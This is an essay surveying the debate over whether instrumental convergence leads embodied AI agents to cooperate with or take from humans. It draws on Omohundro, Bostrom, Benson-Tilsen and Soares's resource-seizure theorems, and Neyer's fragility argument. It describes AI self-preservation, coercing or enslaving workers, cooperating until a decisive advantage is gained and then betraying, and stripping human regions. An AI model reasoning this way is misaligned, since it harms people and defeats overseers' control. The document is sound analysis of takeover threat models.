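# Whether instrumental convergence favours cooperation between embodied AI agents and humans

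## What the question asks

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same subgoals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and pursues a subgoal because it helps with something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the tax return as an everyday example. Hardly anyone wants to file a tax return for its own sake, but a person who wants to raise a family and a person who wants to sail round the world both have reason to file one, since trouble with the tax office would get in the way of either plan. We could therefore guess that a stranger files a tax return without knowing anything about their ambitions.

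Most writers who apply the claim to artificial intelligence take it as a warning. If almost any capable AI system will try to survive and gather resources, it may end up fighting people to do so. A smaller group draws the opposite lesson for machines with bodies. A machine that breaks down and needs others to repair it may do better by keeping them alive and helping them.

### The convergent subgoals

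The AI researcher Steve Omohundro drew up the first well-known list in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The first drive is to model its own workings and improve itself. A system that improves itself will then tend to make its goals explicit as a utility function (a rule that scores each outcome by how much the agent prefers it) and to act more like the rational agent of economic theory. It will protect its utility function from alteration, whatever it uses to measure its success from corruption, and itself from harm. Lastly, it will acquire resources and try to use them efficiently. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, regrouped these drives under four headings: self-protection, resource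 acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

Bostrom lists five instrumental goals. An agent whose goal lies partly in the future has reason to survive so it can keep working towards that goal (self-preservation). It also has reason to keep its final goals from changing, since a later version of itself with other goals would work for something else (goal-content integrity). Better reasoning (cognitive enhancement), better tools (technological perfection), and more matter, energy and computing power (resource acquisition) help with most projects.

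He attached conditions to the list. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own. Gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to do it, or for one that competes with others of similar power. His main case is a superintelligence, whose reasoning far exceeds that of any human. An agent's instrumental reasons therefore depend on its situation, including what other agents can do for it or to it.

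Neither list includes cooperation. Omohundro's later version mentions trade, but only as the first of several ways to get what others own, which also include manipulation, theft and murder. To count as a convergent subgoal under Bostrom's definition, cooperation would have to raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. The condition about goals is fairly easy to meet. Working hardware, for example, helps an agent that calculates digits of pi as much as one that makes paperclips. The condition about situations is much harder to meet, because cooperating with people might help an AI while it is weak or dependent on them and stop helping afterwards. Most of the disagreement is about whether cooperation meets this second condition.

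### From shared subgoals to conflict

The usual inference from these lists to conflict also requires an indifferent agent, one whose final goals give no weight to what happens to people. Bostrom argues that such an agent could be highly intelligent, because more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give indifference an exact definition. They divide the universe into n regions and let the agent's utility be the sum of a separate utility for each region:

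U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the state of region i. The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ takes the same value whatever state that region is in. It acts there only to gain resources for use elsewhere. If people live in the region, the agent bears them no ill will, and will treat them well or badly depending on which serves its goal elsewhere. The question is therefore worth asking about indifferent agents in particular, since an agent that already cared about people would need no instrumental reason to help them.

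Omohundro illustrates the inference with a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. If it expects an engineer to keep trying, it has reason to stop the engineer permanently. Money buys chess books and tutors, so it also has reason to rob banks. Its goal gives it no reason not to do these things. Omohundro makes the general point in the transcript of a 2008 talk (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) that more space, time, matter and free energy help with almost all goals, and that the system has no built-in concern about whom it hurts in getting them. Bostrom adds that human beings might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources.

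However, having a reason to rob a bank does not make robbery the robot's best plan. Banks have guards, and a robot that plays chess well could probably earn the money. Even if taking resources from people would help an agent, we can expect it to do so only where that is easier or safer than the alternatives.

Thorstad (2026) raises a related objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that the case for expecting AI to disempower humanity rests on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough. If he is right, the forecast of conflict loses much of its support, but that does not support the forecast of cooperation, which also needs a strong version, on which agents with nearly any goal have more reason to help people than to do anything else with them. Omohundro did not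 think the bad outcome was inevitable. He wanted designers to give AI systems cooperative goals, and laws and enforcement to restrain the systems as they do human sociopaths.

### What counts as an embodied agent

Here, an embodied agent is one made of physical parts that wear out, with limited senses, in a world it can only partly predict. Robots fit this definition, and so do programs in data centres, which depend on processors, memory chips, network cables, cooling pumps and a power station, any of which can fail. These programs learn about their surroundings through sensors, logs and messages, some of which will be wrong or out of date. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, describes an advanced AI of this kind as a fragile machine, more delicate than any animal, because its parts are unlikely to heal themselves as living tissue does.

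The program differs from the robot because software can move to another machine or make exact copies of itself. For that reason, Bostrom thinks preserving one particular body need not matter much to software. The program therefore depends less on any single server, but it still needs servers, since every copy runs on hardware that draws power and eventually needs repair.

An agent can also have a body without needing people. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence without rivals would probably develop spacecraft that repair and reproduce themselves. Their parts would wear out, and an agent that ran on them would be embodied by the definition above, but no human would service them. An argument from embodiment to cooperation therefore needs a further premise about who does the repairs.

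### Four outcomes that the debate runs together

Cooperation means acting so that both sides gain, as in trade or mutual help. An AI that pays technicians to replace its failed processors is cooperating with them. An AI that merely spares people leaves them alone, and they gain nothing from it. An AI might also coerce people, using force or threats to keep them alive and working in conditions they would escape if they could. Finally, an AI might share people's values. What people want for themselves would then be among its final goals, and it would help them even if it got nothing back.

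An argument for one of these outcomes need not support the others. Suppose that a program whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi runs in a single data centre, and that only human technicians can replace its failed processors. The program has a strong reason to keep the technicians alive and working. It may have no reason to pay them, since threats might keep them working just as reliably and for less money. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raises this problem in a comment on Neyer's essay, noting that many rulers who needed cheap labour got it by enslaving people. The program's reason to keep the technicians alive extends to a farmer on another continent only if it concludes that the technicians or the makers of its processors depend on that farmer. The program could have this reason without caring about the technicians themselves, and would lose it once a machine could replace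 the processors more cheaply.

Other arguments suggest only that agents would spare people, not that they would cooperate with them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite the physicist Frank Tipler for the claim that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Even if resources are that abundant, an agent with plenty of everything has less to gain from trading with people, so Tipler's argument gives little reason to expect cooperation. A talk abstract on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), describes another route to peaceful coexistence, in which each party makes itself so complex that its rivals must waste resources on sensing and modelling it. Posing a hard problem seems to be easier than solving one, so a weaker party may be able to make itself too much work for a stronger one to bother with. People who protected themselves in this way would be safe, but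 they would not have gained the agents' cooperation.

### Cooperating now and cooperating permanently

Any of these outcomes may be temporary, which Bostrom sees as the main danger. He grants that somebody might set up a situation in which an indifferent agent serves its own goal best by promoting human welfare. But if an agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi later expected to get more of them by destroying humanity than by continuing to cooperate, it would stop cooperating at once. Its final goal would not have changed, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence about what it would do in the new situation.

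The change that writers most often have in mind is an agent gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority to get its way against all opposition. Bostrom suggests that the first superintelligence might gain such an advantage and use it to shape the future to its own preferences. Human resistance could not stop an agent in that position, but the agent might still need human labour. An AI's need to avoid human resistance and its need for human labour can end years apart. If the first ended before the second, the AI would be in the position of the rulers in Ngo's objection.

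People could also lose their usefulness slowly. Ngo accepted Neyer's essay as a good argument against an AI suddenly killing humans, but not against one that gradually automates human work and takes over human decisions. Neyer welcomed the distinction and replied that they could now discuss what a gradual replacement would look like. He proposed one warning sign, a sealed data centre whose machines repair everything inside it.

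Bostrom points out that an agent can miss profitable deals if its partners do not trust it to keep its side of the bargain. To gain their trust, it might adopt keeping promises as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. This could turn cooperation that is useful now into lasting cooperation. It works only if people can inspect an AI's goals, and only if the AI needs the deal badly enough to give up the freedom to break it.

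### How the dispute developed

The argument about cooperation is as old as the lists of convergent subgoals. In 2007 J. Storrs Hall suggested that powerful AI systems would behave ethically in order to gain from trade, and in 2008 Mark Waser argued that cooperation is itself a convergent subgoal. Waser's *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014) revisits that argument and the 2010 reply by Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman, who asked what happens if the AI is too powerful for people to threaten. Benson-Tilsen and Soares then answered Hall and Waser with a mathematical model in which agents trade only as long as they gain more by trading than by seizing. In 2022 Neyer, who had worked on data-centre reliability at Google and called himself an amateur in the field, objected that the agent in this model knows everything, never wears out and depends on nobody. He argued that it therefore has none of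 the weaknesses that would make a real machine careful.

One view is that a physical agent does better by cooperating, because it needs other agents and cannot be sure which of them it could do without. The opposing view is that a capable agent does better by taking what it needs, because it would become more powerful than people and could then build replacements for whatever they had supplied. A third view concerns what an AI would want rather than what would benefit it, and holds that needs like those of a human body might shape its motives and make it considerate.

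Much of the disagreement is about three points. Relative power matters because it affects how much an agent would lose by taking something by force. Dependence on human labour matters for as long as only people can keep the hardware running, and estimates of how long that will be differ widely. Unpredictability is the hardest point to settle. If an AI cannot fully predict the world, people might be worth keeping as repairers who can handle unexpected problems, or they might be another source of unpredictability.

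## The case that a physical agent does better by cooperating

In 2008 Mark Waser described ethics as an attractor in the space of intelligent behaviour. An attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom. Waser restated the claim in *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2008), where he limited it to goal-driven systems and attributed human wrongdoing to a lack of foresight and intelligence. If he is right, agents with many different goals will behave more ethically as they get better at planning.

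Waser cited the primatologist Frans de Waal, who observed that humans descend from a long line of animals that had to live in groups to survive. This may explain why people cooperate, but a machine would have the same reason only if it couldn't survive alone either. Waser proposed widening the definition of intelligence to include the desire to live and work with others in an inclusive community. An intelligent machine would then pose no danger, but only because a capable machine without that desire wouldn't count as intelligent.

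### Gains from trade and the need for help

In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, Hall appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In his example, a skilled worker can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while her neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, she makes 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys. She then trades him twelve widgets for all eight doohickeys. Without the trade, she would have needed eight and a half hours to make what she now has, and Joe would have needed twelve hours to make his twelve widgets. Both gain because a doohickey takes her as long to make as two widgets but takes Joe only as long as one, so they both benefit from any exchange rate between one and two widgets per doohickey. Hall concluded that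 AIs would still gain from trading with people after becoming far more productive than them.

However, the gain to the stronger party can be tiny. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person spends 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI spends 5 joules on a hamburger and 20 on a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. Comparative advantage therefore gives an agent a reason to prefer trade to no contact, but no reason to prefer trade to theft. If the AI took the 10,000 joules that the person spent on the video, it could make 500 videos itself.

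Trade may also benefit an AI only for a while. According to Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, a single AI of human ability would make faster progress by working as an accountant and spending its pay on better hardware each year than by trying to redesign itself. It would have reason to stop trading only once it could improve itself as fast as commercial hardware was improving.

Hall had other reasons for optimism. In tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, a strategy called tit-for-tat did well by cooperating with others that cooperated, and Hall expected AIs to find such partners more reliably than people do. An AI with no natural lifespan would also have to hide any crime forever. He conceded that AIs could differ in ability much more than humans do, which might remove the incentive to return favours. But he thought a sudden leap ahead was unlikely, and argued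 in *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) that runaway self-improvement would require a whole community of AIs working at the level of research scientists. He believed this partly because computers were bad at writing programs, which is no longer true.

An older argument for cooperation rests on agents' limitations rather than on profit. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds it in Immanuel Kant's case for a duty to help others in need. On a common reading of Kant, agents with limited bodies and minds will sometimes need help to achieve their goals, whatever those goals are. Each therefore has a reason to want to live among others disposed to help. Sharadin points out that philosophers have usually drawn hopeful conclusions like this from instrumental reasons that nearly all agents share, while Bostrom drew a frightening one.

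An agent could want people to be helpful, though, without helping anyone itself. Kant derived a duty to help from the moral principle that we should act only on rules we could want everyone to follow, but an indifferent AI need not accept that principle. The argument would give such an AI a reason to help people only if its help was what kept them able and willing to help it.

### Three simplifications that hide an agent's risks

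Neyer tried to show that this is the situation of any physical machine. He thought that Waser's claim holds only once we take into account that agents are frail, ignorant, dependent on each other and impermanent. His target was the mathematical model in which Benson-Tilsen and Soares showed that an agent will usually strip resources from places it is indifferent to. He accepted that the result follows from the model's assumptions, but he objected to three of them:

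- The agent knows the state of the whole universe, without needing sensors or a map.
- The agent owns and uses resources but is not made of them.
- Resources never decay. (In the model, whatever the agent leaves unused at one step is still there at the next.)

Neyer grants that each assumption is harmless by itself. We could treat knowledge as one more resource for an ignorant agent to gather. It would not matter that an agent was made of resources if those resources lasted forever and it could see them all. Decay would only slow down an agent that knew everything, because it would know when each part would fail and could have a replacement ready.

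A real agent can harm itself by accident, which the agent in the model can never do, because its parts wear out and it doesn't always know which ones have failed or fully know what each part depends on. The failed parts may include the sensors and processors it would use to find out.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged two of these limitations, writing that their agent was more or less omniscient and that its separation from its environment made self-preservation awkward to represent. They expected that a model of a limited agent might reveal new convergent subgoals, such as gathering information about mathematical truths that are hard to compute. Neyer proposes that supporting other agents is one of these missing subgoals.

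He also sketched a more realistic model. The agent's map of the world would be a resource that takes time and energy to consult. The agent itself would be a network of parts linked by arrows showing what depends on what, and every part would have some chance of breaking or giving wrong results at each step. Neyer did not work this model out mathematically, so his conclusion is an informal argument set against a proof. His arrows never form loops, which favours the agent, because real dependencies are often circular. Power stations, for example, rely on computers that rely on power stations.

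### The four risks

The other risks build on the risk of breakdown. When a processor fails, an AI needs technicians to replace it and somebody to make the new one. Neyer points out that the AI might not know whether the manufacturer was in good health, and that if international trade collapsed, it might find that nobody sold that kind of processor any more.

Even rare failures add up in a machine with many essential parts. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 parts, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent and nobody repairs anything, the chance that every part lasts the year is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. A stock of spares would greatly improve these odds. It would help less against an event that cut off the supply of every part at once, which is the kind of event Neyer stresses.

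The next risk concerns the self-other boundary, an agent's own estimate of which parts of the world it depends on and which it can safely use up. An AI needs at least a working power station. Neyer asks whether it would regard the station as part of itself and, if so, what would stop it from regarding the station's workers the same way. He suspects that no complex agent could compute exactly where its dependencies end. In a comment on Neyer's essay, Aaro Salosensaari imagined an AI that understood computers but not the economy that makes them. It might copy itself into every data centre it could reach, leave no computing power for anything else, and so damage people's ability to build more computers.

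Growth makes the boundary harder to track, and each new possession needs monitoring and maintenance. For example, an AI might send out a probe to measure gas deposits, fail to notice that the probe's sensor had broken after a few weeks, and plan a large extraction project where there is no gas. Neyer criticises a model in which more resources never leave an agent worse off, and concludes that there are probably limits to how far any agent can safely expand. This alone would give an AI a reason to grow slowly or stay small, but not a reason to help anyone.

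Neyer thinks an AI that copies itself for protection takes on a new risk. Suppose an AI runs in two data centres and each copy concludes that the other is damaged. Neither can settle the matter by its own judgement, because damage to that judgement would explain the disagreement equally well. The original could build a kill switch into the copy, but this would help only if the original never went wrong. Neyer compares copying to cell division, which creates a new living thing that might compete with the old one.

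### Why mistakes about the boundary are lopsided

Neyer's conclusion depends on the difference between two mistakes. If an AI draws its boundary too widely, it leaves alone things that it could have used, and takes longer to reach its goal. If it draws the boundary too narrowly, it may destroy something it cannot live without. His argument then goes like this:

1. An embodied agent has parts that fail, and it cannot replace all of them without other agents.
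2. Its map of the world is incomplete, so it cannot tell exactly which things and which agents it depends on.
3. Destroying something it depends on could end its existence, and with it the pursuit of almost any final goal.
4. Leaving alone something it does not depend on usually costs it only time and resources.
5. When in doubt, it therefore does better to treat other agents as dependencies and to support them.

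Since nothing here mentions a particular final goal, Neyer infers that supporting the agents one depends on is a convergent subgoal.

Suppose an AI is deciding whether to strip a town for materials. Let p be the chance that it depends on the town, v the value of the materials if it doesn't, and L its loss if it does. Stripping the town gains it (1 − p)v − pL on average, which is negative whenever p is greater than v/(v + L). This threshold falls as L grows relative to v. If L is 999 times v, the AI does better on average by leaving the town alone whenever p is above one in a thousand.

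However, the people in the town might endanger the AI. Neyer accepts that agents the AI leaves alone might outcompete it or turn it off, but argues that including other agents within the boundary makes this less likely. Suppose there is still a chance q that the town will destroy the AI if left standing, and that stripping the town removes the danger. Leaving the town alone is then better only if (p − q)L is greater than (1 − p)v. When L is very large, this roughly means that p must be greater than q, so the lopsidedness protects people only if the AI is more likely to need them than to be destroyed by them.

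Neyer took the argument further in *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, an essay he entered for a prize from the Future Fund, a grant-maker. He claimed that an AI would lower its own risk by supporting people's wellbeing as well as keeping them alive. He added that an intelligence facing very different risks from the AI's could be a good hedge. For instance, a software fault might disable every copy of a program but not harm the people who could restart it.

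Under this extended argument, an agent pursuing almost any goal over the long run should increase the number and diversity of agents that have an interest in keeping it alive, because nobody can predict a chaotic world far ahead. It would look for others whose goals were roughly compatible with its own, work out which subgoals they needed to achieve, and help them do so.

This plan is more ambitious than protecting one's suppliers, and harder to defend because every additional agent could become an enemy. It also doesn't require the agents to be human. An AI could follow it by building many kinds of machine that needed it to survive, and might find them easier to please.

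Neyer similarly advises people in the first essay that they might be safer with many different agents in the world than with a single agent pursuing one objective without limit. Donald Hobson replied in a comment that people could get caught in the crossfire between an AI whose goal was paperclips and one whose goal was staples.

### Does the argument cover everyone?

The argument applies most directly to the people in an AI's supply chain. Neyer believes this is a very large group, since people along trade routes all over the world help keep computers running. But his first essay ends by recommending support for all complex agents in the AI's surroundings. The supply chain alone cannot justify that, so the case for supporting agents outside it has to rest on uncertainty about where the boundary lies.

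An AI could reduce this uncertainty at little risk. It might cut off a small town's electricity for a month and see whether anything it needed stopped arriving. If nothing did, it could try a larger town. An agent that worried about its dependencies would have good reason to run such tests, and each one could remove some people's protection. Hobson expected a capable AI to understand a power station at least as well as Neyer does, and to know exactly which agents it wanted to support, which he did not think would include humans.

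Uncertainty could also justify protecting too much. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of needing a town is enough reason for an agent to preserve it, the same reasoning may apply to forests, coal mines and rival AIs. An agent that refused to disturb anything it might need could hardly act at all. It would have to choose what to protect, and would need a further reason to include all of humanity. One possible reason is the hedge humans provide against different risks, but a few thousand people with the right skills might provide most of that value.

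An AI also might not do what would benefit it. Salosensaari noted that an AI might try to run a chip factory more efficiently than the existing economy does, get its model wrong, and wreck the economy. This would be against the AI's own interests, but people would still be harmed. Neyer suggested that large unaligned agents might keep killing themselves by accident. Hobson answered that this could not protect people for long, because the twentieth such AI would learn from the failures of the others.

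### Does it support people's wellbeing or only their work?

In a follow-up essay, Neyer gives two reasons for an AI to keep people around: the supply chain would be difficult to replace, and a different kind of intelligence is valuable as a hedge. Both are reasons to keep people alive, and the first is also a reason to keep them working, but neither requires them to be free or happy. One reader suggested that an AI would probably keep humans in a prison or a zoo, with no real power.

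The best argument that an AI would benefit from human wellbeing is that its senses are limited. Repairs involve unexpected problems, and a technician working under threat can hide a fault, do a job badly or sabotage the machine. An AI that relied on the technician to diagnose its faults could not always detect this, so it might get better service from people who wanted it to keep running. Those people would also need schools, hospitals and reliable suppliers, which would give the AI some reason to keep a large part of society in good order.

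Figures that Hall took from a 2006 World Bank report are consistent with this argument. In high-income countries, natural resources made up only about 2 per cent of wealth per person, while skills, institutions and other intangible assets made up about 80 per cent. An AI that seized such a country's land and factories but ruined its institutions would lose most of what made the country productive. However, the figures compare human societies with each other, so they can't be used to work out how much human skill an AI would need. They also give an AI little reason to look after people whose work it doesn't need.

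Ngo had objected that rulers who needed cheap labour often enslaved people. Neyer agreed that this was a real risk, but doubted that an AI could enslave humanity without a single world government. As long as several states were independent, he argued, any that stayed free would keep attacking the AI's hardware in the others. This is reasonable, but it no longer has much to do with repairs. On this argument, people would be safe from slavery because some of them could still fight back, and they could lose that ability while the AI still needed their labour.

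### Helpful strangers and dangerous copies

Hobson's most interesting objection is that the argument is inconsistent. Neyer treats other agents as so useful that an AI will support people whose goals are nothing like its own, yet so dangerous that it should hesitate to make an exact copy of itself. A human with different goals would seem to be a greater risk than a copy with the same goals. Ngo made a similar point. He could imagine an AI that did not fully trust its copies but trusted them far more than the rest of the world, and that was nice to them while betraying everyone else.

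Neyer did not answer the charge directly, but his position suggests a reply. Another agent can be useful to an AI because it supplies something the AI lacks, and dangerous because it wants the same resources. A copy of the AI needs the same processors and electricity, and knows how to use them. It is also likely to fail in the same ways, since it has the same design and perhaps the same suppliers. A technician has no use for a million processors and can do repairs that neither the AI nor its copy can do. The AI can therefore consistently value the technician and be wary of the copy.

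Salosensaari added a reason to doubt that copies would stay loyal. Two copies in different places receive different inputs and end up in different states, so one might change its goals and pretend to cooperate while planning to take the other's resources. The original might prefer to create a limited subroutine that could prove its goals had not changed and would shut down after finishing its task. But to build one, the AI would have to solve much the same problem that people face in trying to make AI safe, and Salosensaari saw no reason to assume that it would find this easy.

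This reply shows that Neyer's position is consistent, but not that an AI should prefer people to copies. People also use electricity and land, and they can turn machines off. If the possibility of disagreement counts against a copy, it must count against people as well. An AI might also make its copies safer. Hobson suggested running three and having them decide by majority vote, so that a single damaged copy would be outvoted.

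Neyer also says that an AI that could die would need other agents to share its goals so that they could carry on its work. Copies of the AI would fill that role much better than people would. A technician might keep a pi-calculating program running for decades, but would be unlikely to go on calculating digits of pi after the program had broken down for good. People can still help such an AI, but only as long as they can do something for it that it and its copies cannot do themselves.

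## The case that a capable agent does better by taking

An AI that needs something people have could take it instead of trading for it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares made this argument in reply to Hall and Waser, and they modelled when an agent would seek resources in a place it is indifferent to.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that we may be unable to foresee a superintelligent machine's plans and still expect it to end up with more resources than it started with. They are replying to the objection that nobody can predict what such a machine would do. They compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger program, where you can't foresee its next move but can be almost certain it will win.

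### How the model works

The model's universe consists of n regions. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for each region i, and that action and the region's current state sᵢ determine the region's next state. The regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, which it can gather in one region and use in another.

Most actions need resources. At each step, the agent holds a set of resources and divides some of them among the regions. Its options in region i depend on the share Rᵢ that it commits there. An action may use up those resources, return them or produce new ones, and anything the agent hasn't committed carries over to the next step. Besides matter and energy, resources can include a furnace, which lets the agent turn ore into steel, or a rocket, which lets it act in a region it couldn't reach before.

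A strategy specifies the agent's actions and resource allocations in every region at every step. It is feasible if the agent always has enough resources for its next actions. The agent values only the final state of each region, and it carries out the feasible strategy with the highest utility summed across regions.

### Cheap lunches and free lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action null if it produces no new resources. Let Tᵢ(Rᵢ, a, sᵢ) stand for the resources that the agent gets back from region i when it commits Rᵢ and takes action a. An action is null if everything that comes back is something the agent put in:

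Tᵢ(Rᵢ, a, sᵢ) ⊆ Rᵢ

An action preserves resources if everything the agent put in comes back, perhaps with something extra:

Tᵢ(Rᵢ, a, sᵢ) ⊇ Rᵢ

A cheap lunch is a plan for a single region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is non-null. The agent may have to lend the region some resources, but it gets them all back and gains something. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources from outside the region.

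Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a "cheap lunch", because panels take energy to make but later generate at least that much. Their definition is stricter than this example, since it requires each step to return whatever it used. A panel that takes a year to generate the energy used to make it would qualify only if a step of the model lasted at least a year.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" proves three theorems about an agent's behaviour in a region i. Each theorem involves a cheap lunch compatible with the agent's plans for the other regions, meaning it borrows only resources those plans leave free.

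Theorem 1 shows that if an agent is indifferent to region i, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i. To prove this, we start with that optimal strategy and, if it takes nothing from region i, swap in the cheap lunch. The agent then has at least as many resources as before at every step, so it can still do everything it had planned elsewhere. Region i may end up in a different state, but the agent doesn't care. The new strategy is therefore exactly as good as the old one, so the agent could also ignore the region.

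A free lunch borrows no resources, so an agent can take it alongside any strategy. An indifferent agent therefore loses nothing by taking one, whatever its final goal.

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the agent is certain to act. Let u be the highest utility that it can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose that a compatible cheap lunch in region i would supply everything needed for a better plan b in the other regions:

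U(b) > u

Every optimal strategy of an indifferent agent then includes a non-null action in region i. A strategy that gets nothing from region i can score at most u in the other regions, while the cheap lunch and plan b together score more there. Region i adds the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't affect which is higher.

Theorem 3 extends this to agents that care somewhat about region i. Let Δuᵢ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of region i, as the agent judges them. The agent is still certain to take a non-null action there if:

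U(b) > u + Δuᵢ

Even if the agent turned region i from its best state into its worst, it would lose only Δuᵢ and would gain more than that elsewhere. If the agent would lose 5 units of utility by ruining the region and the resources are worth 6 elsewhere, it will pursue them. If they are worth only 4, the theorem doesn't apply and the agent might leave the region alone.

Buying steel from people is a non-null action, just as stealing it is, because the agent gains steel either way. The theorems establish that an indifferent agent will get resources from the region where people live whenever those resources would help it elsewhere. Whether it buys or seizes them depends on which leaves it better off.

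### A small universe of bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy model of energy called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is either ordered (0 or 1) or disordered (X). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. At each step, it can burn at most one bit and change at most one bit in each region. It wants ones, and its utility is the number of ones in each region multiplied by the weight it gives that region, added up over all regions.

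Suppose people live in a region with two ordered bits, and the agent gives that region weight 0. Another region has two zeros and weight 1, and the agent starts with no energy. If it leaves the people alone, it has to burn one zero to turn the other into a one, and ends with a utility of 1. If it burns both of the people's bits, it has enough energy to turn both zeros into ones, and ends with a utility of 2. It therefore burns both bits in the human region, although it is indifferent to the people there.

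Giving the human region some weight can protect it. Suppose both the people's bits are ones and the region has weight w. Leaving the region alone now gives the agent 1 + 2w, while stripping it still gives 2, so the agent strips it only if w is less than 0.5. Theorem 3 gives the same answer, with u = 1, U(b) = 2 and Δuᵢ = 2w.

However, an agent can value the human region without valuing what people want there. Suppose that the people want their bits to read 1, 0 and that the bits already do. The agent prefers ones, so it has three main options:

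| What the agent does | Utility |
|---|---|
| Leaves the people's bits as they are | w + 1 |
| Burns both of the people's bits | 2 |
| Burns one of its own zeros and overwrites the people's 0 | 2w |

The agent does best by burning the people's bits if w is less than 1, and by overwriting their 0 if w is greater than 1. The people get what they want only if w is exactly 1, so that all three options tie, and the agent happens to choose the right one. Similarly, Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a powerful agent in the real world either to use up the region where people live or to rearrange it to suit its own preferences, which are unlikely to match something as complicated as human preferences.

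Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the agent doesn't choose these weights. Its designers presumably do, and they could give the human region a large one. The agent would then want to move resources into that region from elsewhere. He adds that the claims about human preferences go beyond the theorems. The example supports his point about the direction of the transfer, since an agent with a large w burns its own bits to improve the people's region. But the people still lose their 0. To help them, the designers would have to make the agent value the pattern the people want, which a large weight alone doesn't do.

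Nothing in the Bit Universe can harm the agent, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a crude way to represent its death, in which certain states leave it with only actions that have no effect. We can use this to add danger to the earlier example, in which the human region has weight 0. Suppose that stripping the region carries a chance q of halting the agent before it can use the energy. The agent then expects a utility of 2(1 − q) from stripping the region, compared with a certain 1 from leaving it alone, so stripping gives the higher expected utility only when q is below 0.5.

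The calculation is the same whether the danger comes from people fighting back or from the agent wrecking something it needs. In these terms, Neyer's objection to the model is that it sets q, the chance of the agent being halted, to zero. But a positive q doesn't always protect people. In this example, the agent would accept a 49 per cent chance of being halted.

### When the agent would trade

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent trades whenever trade gets it more than force would, so they accept that Waser is right when trade is the easiest way to get resources from people. They consider it reasonable to assume that trade is easiest while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. That assumption would fail if an agent gained a decisive strategic advantage and could get far more by rearranging a region than by trading with the people there. For example, the agent might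 cover the land with robotic laboratories at the expense of living things, and people would be unable to stop it.

A simple calculation shows how cooperation could give way to taking. Suppose that trading with people brings an agent one unit of energy a year, and that stripping their region would bring ten units once and end the trade. Over a hundred years, the agent would get 10 units if it stripped the region at the start and 100 if it only traded. It would get the most, 109 units, by trading reliably for ninety-nine years and stripping the region in the last.

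This last-minute betrayal depends on a known final year, which real agents may not have, but the incentive to replace people does not. If the agent could fill the region with machines that brought in two units a year, it would do best to strip the region in the first year, for a total of 208 units. Trade with people would still leave the agent better off than no contact, as Hall argued, but they would be living on land that the agent could use more profitably.

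Benson-Tilsen and Soares also reject Tipler's suggestion that powerful agents would ignore people because resources are so abundant elsewhere. An agent that can mine the asteroid belt can strip the Earth as well. It would spare the Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, which they doubt, given how easily people already obtain a surplus. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter, or about ten days' worth of sunlight. An AI that wanted energy would therefore gain much more in the long run by covering the land with solar panels than by burning what grew there, though people could starve in either case.

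Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that because their agent is more or less omniscient, their model can't be used to predict when a limited agent would begin to seize resources. They are confident only that a sufficiently powerful agent would probably do so if it could work out how. The model includes other agents only as parts of a region whose responses the agent can predict, so it can't represent a contest between equals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that later models could treat the agent as part of its own environment. Without such a model, the theorems describe an AI so capable that its ignorance and fragility no longer matter, and they don't show how capable it would have to be.

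### The argument from indifference

The argument can also be made without mathematics. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks what would happen to people if an AI were completely indifferent to them. He points out that the AI could kill them without having any use for their bodies. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, for example, the Earth would freeze. The energy on Earth would still be worth something to the AI, even though the sun has far more. Burning the Earth's living matter as well might speed up its work, so that its space probes could reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them too far away.

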